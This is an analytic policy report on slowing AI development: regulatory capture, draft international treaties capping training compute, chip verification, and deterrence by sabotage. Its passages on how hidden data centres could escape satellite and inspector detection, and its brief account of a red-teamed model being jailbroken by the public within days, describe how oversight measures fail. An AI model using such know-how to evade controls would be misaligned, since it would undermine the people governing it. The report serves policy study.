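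The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had an obvious interest in saying so, but China would have to accept second place under a plan that combines a slower pace with chip restrictions. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

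By the end of November, the companies had waited eleven weeks for help. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, while models kept getting more powerful. Members of Congress had only made proposals.

### Would the rules entrench the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, especially if they sell one family of models, but businesses that make many small custom models can't. As a hypothetical example, compliance costs of $10 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion and 25 per cent for one with $40 million.

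*National Review* also distrusted market leaders who ask for regulation, and thought regulation would turn them into something like protected utilities. Vance compared their requests to a Trojan horse. Others read the September essay as marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares.

A reply from Anthropic's side, preserved by The Code, says the company tries to design rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. California's AI safety law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic would also prefer pacing that restrains only the very best models and leaves everyone else free to catch up. That answers much of Sacks's objection about costs, since most of the small custom models he has in mind would fall outside the rules.

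Safety advocates reply to Sacks differently, arguing that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This conflicts with the other reply, because if small companies are exempt to spare them the burden, the rules won't cover the dangers their models create. A law could instead apply to any model above a certain level of capability, whoever built it. But a growing company would then face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor to Anthropic and OpenAI. Rules that cover everyone who could cause a catastrophe will probably give large companies some advantage.

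Whether that advantage is acceptable depends on how dangerous the models are, not on the companies' motives. DuPont could hope to profit from limits on CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol still protected the ozone layer. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason for legislators to write the exemptions and thresholds themselves. It explains the companies' requests for regulation better than it explains OpenAI's decision to abandon a training run, though a company may also pause after a security breach to protect its reputation.

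### Would they stop if others stopped?

Some of the companies have made real sacrifices without a guarantee that their rivals would do the same, so their concern is probably sincere. But no company is known to have slowed down because another did, or to have offered a specific delay that a rival could match. Antitrust law may be part of the reason. Until a company makes such an offer, outsiders can't know how its rivals would respond.

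The calls for regulation don't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma have reason to ask for a law that binds them all while they continue to build, whereas those in an assurance game might need only reliable information about each other. Amodei writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", which suggests he doesn't expect every company to hold back voluntarily, even if most would.

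The companies' willingness to wait may also shrink as the prize gets closer. So far they have given up weeks, and none of them expected that to lose them the whole race. In Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperation is hardest near the end, and the teams in Intelligence Rising almost never held back at the last step.

Anthropic's delay will provide some further evidence in January, when the company has to decide whether to extend it. If OpenAI and Google have used the time to pull ahead, Amodei will find it harder to justify an extension to his shareholders. If they have also slowed down, outsiders will need to know why, because a rival that slows down to repair its own systems can look just like one that does so in response to Anthropic's restraint.

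## Proposed international agreements on AI

An American law to slow AI would not bind companies in China, so several groups of researchers have drafted agreements between states. No government has adopted one. The drafts still help in judging whether an agreement could work, because each must specify who has to join, what members give up, how they check on each other, and what they do about a country that refuses.

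### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a complete treaty with a commentary on each article. They think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until people had solved that problem, which could take decades.

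Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by only those two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years. Nearly every other country would therefore have to join, and Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring most of them in.

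The treaty limits the computation used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. It measures this computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
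| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training computation makes a model dangerous. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the limit, and many were free to download. Nobody could recall the downloaded copies, so the treaty would only limit further training of existing models, to 10²³ operations.

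To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, members would have to declare every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and open it to inspectors. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so it would be hard to break the ban with a group of chips too small to declare. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

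Limits on computation would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it. The treaty would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach the research it prohibits, though work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but they concede that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers might escape notice.

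A government could also use these powers to surveil its citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that risk, but argue that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence.

Treaty members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out. If there were credible evidence that any country was about to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres, normally after trying sanctions. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that never signed would not be bound by that promise, and if it had nuclear weapons, an attack could start a nuclear war. This part of the treaty is much more plausible against a small state than against a great power that refused to join.

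### Precedents and weak points

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for almost every article of their proposed agreement. The Washington naval treaty set limits below what navies already had, so its members had to scrap ships. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A 1946 American law made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. From 1994 an international centre kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, doesn't belong to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under a special arrangement, and could accept inspections under an AI agreement in the same way.

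Scher and colleagues note that precedents show that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work. Some of these precedents are discouraging. The short-notice "challenge inspections" they propose come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have never used them. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for attacking states that break the rules, but after those strikes inspectors lost track of most of Iran's nuclear material.

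The treaty's rule for challenge inspections is also weak. The Executive Council must approve each one unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, the two countries with the most reason to suspect each other. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, so neither would have the right to search a suspicious building in the other. Each would still have satellites, spies, inspectors at declared sites, and whistleblowers, to whom members promise asylum.

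One of the treaty's assumptions is probably out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could focus on training. AI systems now increasingly help build their successors, so inspectors would also have to check what models are used for, which is harder and more intrusive.

### When the limits would end

The treaty has no end date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking machines. Finke instead proposes a five-year agreement, and assumes that China and the members of NATO sign it. A new organisation would spend those years working out the conditions for raising the limits. If the members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke recommends only four months'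 notice for leaving, because the fastest expansion of a major data centre has taken four months and members will want time to stay ahead of an outsider that has begun to build.

The two plans let different governments decide how long the limits last. Under Finke's plan, the government least worried about AI could end the limits by refusing to extend them. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to relax them, though the other could still leave. A government that fears being trapped will prefer Finke's plan, while one that fears superintelligence will prefer the other.

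It is also hard to say what would show that AI had become safe. A lack of accidents might only mean that the limits were working, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Tests can also mislead. Finke describes a system that withstood 3,000 hours of attempts to make it answer all ten harmful questions in a set. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

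### What inspectors could check now

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into watching declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms produce the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

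Inspectors can examine the chips at a declared site and have the power cut if they aren't satisfied. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. The most thorough audits, which include destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

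Automatic monitoring could reduce the need for foreign inspectors in sensitive buildings, easing the trade-off between transparency and security. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a group of chips without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The method would help check what declared chips are doing but could not reveal undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues think dependable monitoring built into the chips is two to five years away.

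Finding hidden chips is the hardest task. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed every smaller one. A site with the computing power of 1,000 H100s can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

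Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a government deliberately hid it. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach their limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations, which the same site would need more than three years to reach. Inspectors could enforce a higher limit much more reliably, but it would be more likely to allow something dangerous.

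### Export controls as a rehearsal

American export controls on AI chips already give officials a reason to find out where the chips go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that enforcing these controls would let officials test methods for a later treaty. They could inspect a data centre by video or compare a buyer's stated use of the chips with its line of business, both fairly established practices. They could also audit how much computing power cloud companies rent to each customer, which would be new.

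A buyer who wants more chips has a reason to cooperate with these checks, but a government hiding a weapons project does not. Export controls may also make a treaty harder to reach. China is well behind in computing power. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated (*Our latest work*) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China might welcome a limit on everyone, but not one that kept it behind. If it can't buy chips, it also has more reason to build its own chip factories, which foreign inspectors would then have to monitor.

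### What happens to a fixed limit

A limit on computation works only while dangerous models need a lot of it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given AI capability, as measured by test scores, falls about 13-fold a year. If the computation needed to train a model with given abilities fell at the same rate, and the treaty did nothing to slow the fall, the requirement would shrink about 2,200-fold in three years (13 × 13 × 13). A developer who stayed just within a limit of 10²⁴ operations could then train a model as capable as one that takes 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations today.

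To stop capabilities from rising, the members would have to keep lowering the limit. The table shows the limit they would need after three years and how long 16 H100s, the largest group that needs no monitoring, would take to reach it.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Fall over three years | Limit needed (operations) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
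| 13-fold | About 2,200-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 8 hours |

The 13-fold rate may well be too high for this purpose. The treaty counts operations, but Epoch's figure is for the cost of getting answers from a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies cut their prices. Estimates also vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. For training computation itself, Scher and colleagues use an estimate of 3-fold. The LessWrong forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much higher rate, though a commenter called that an overestimate.

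A project that needs 100,000 H100s today, and so is hard to hide, would need only about 3,700 in three years even at the 3-fold rate, and about 46 at the 13-fold rate. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip lagged the most advanced models by a year or less.

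The treaty restricts research to slow this fall in the computation needed. If it slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, the requirement would shrink only about 3.4-fold in three years, and the members could adjust the limit over time. So the treaty would last only as long as its rules on research held, and those rules are the hardest to check. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

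### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of a treaty. Hendrycks runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". A state would not try to dominate the others through superintelligence because it would expect them to sabotage its project, by hacking it or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. No state has to sign anything or admit inspectors, which is an advantage when rivals don't trust each other.

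Without an agreement, nobody has defined what would provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count missiles but not AI capability, and that their assessments of it are often wrong. One government might mistake another's commercial product for a bid for dominance, or miss a real bid. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the Rand Corporation, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the superpowers could cooperate on the NPT only once each was vulnerable to the other, and that an agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

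The threat may also be hard to believe. A government would risk war with a nuclear power only if it expected to lose everything otherwise. Some analysts expect superintelligence to leave an enemy defenceless by finding its submarines or stopping all its missiles. In a volume published by Rand, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could prevent this even if the rival had superintelligence. If so, a nuclear-armed state could survive a rival's success, which weakens the case both for attacking the rival and for racing it.

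This scheme requires a government to strike first, on intelligence that may be wrong, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Seth Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, suggest that states should threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks their AI infrastructure. If rivals made both threats, a single act of sabotage could start a war. Fear of sabotage would also give governments a reason to bury or scatter their data centres, making a later treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues also permit sabotage, but under a treaty that defines what is forbidden and requires the attacker to state publicly what would end the attack. These rules make a mistake less likely, at least between members.

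### Where governments stand

The American government doesn't currently want international limits. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Bills to regulate advanced AI are before Congress, but none has become law. Such a law could set up the inspections and reporting rules that a treaty would need.

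The September agreement between Trump and Xi to share information on AI dangers is a small step, since neither country has to give anything up. Scher and colleagues propose similar information sharing as the first stage of a gradual route to their treaty, followed by notice of large training runs and then by limits. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* reacted with hostility to Amodei's plan, which suggests that China would object to limits combined with chip controls.

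On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027 and hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" there. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts check on them, and AI serves the public good.

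Burnham was relying partly on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to the Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If the cost of a given AI capability fell 13-fold each year, it would drop about tenfold before then.

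The G20 compact has the right members, including the United States and China. But so far it is a set of principles, with no limit on training or capability and no stated consequence for a country that refuses. The G20 also works by consensus, so the American government could block anything stronger. About twenty states and the European Union issued a joint call on AI in September 2026, so Britain is not the only country interested in joint action. But these governments could not restrain most of the leading companies without the United States and China.

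### Does AI fit the comparison with nuclear weapons?

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, and Hatz found 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. AI and nuclear technology are both dual-use, could both cause a catastrophe, and both depend on something scarce that governments can track. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that nuclear history is the longest record of hostile superpowers reaching agreements they could verify. Nuclear history also shows that opinion can change suddenly. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy, an idea that would normally have seemed naive.

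The critics Hatz reviews reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, so limits on it would cost far more. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, while after 1945 nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, that AI is digital and people can improve it in small laboratories, and that it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They also point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, but no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

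That last objection applies more to a treaty that limits what models can do than to one that limits computation, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore fairly good as long as a dangerous model needs thousands of chips in one place. If that number falls to a few dozen, AI will be more like biological weapons, which almost any country could make without others noticing.
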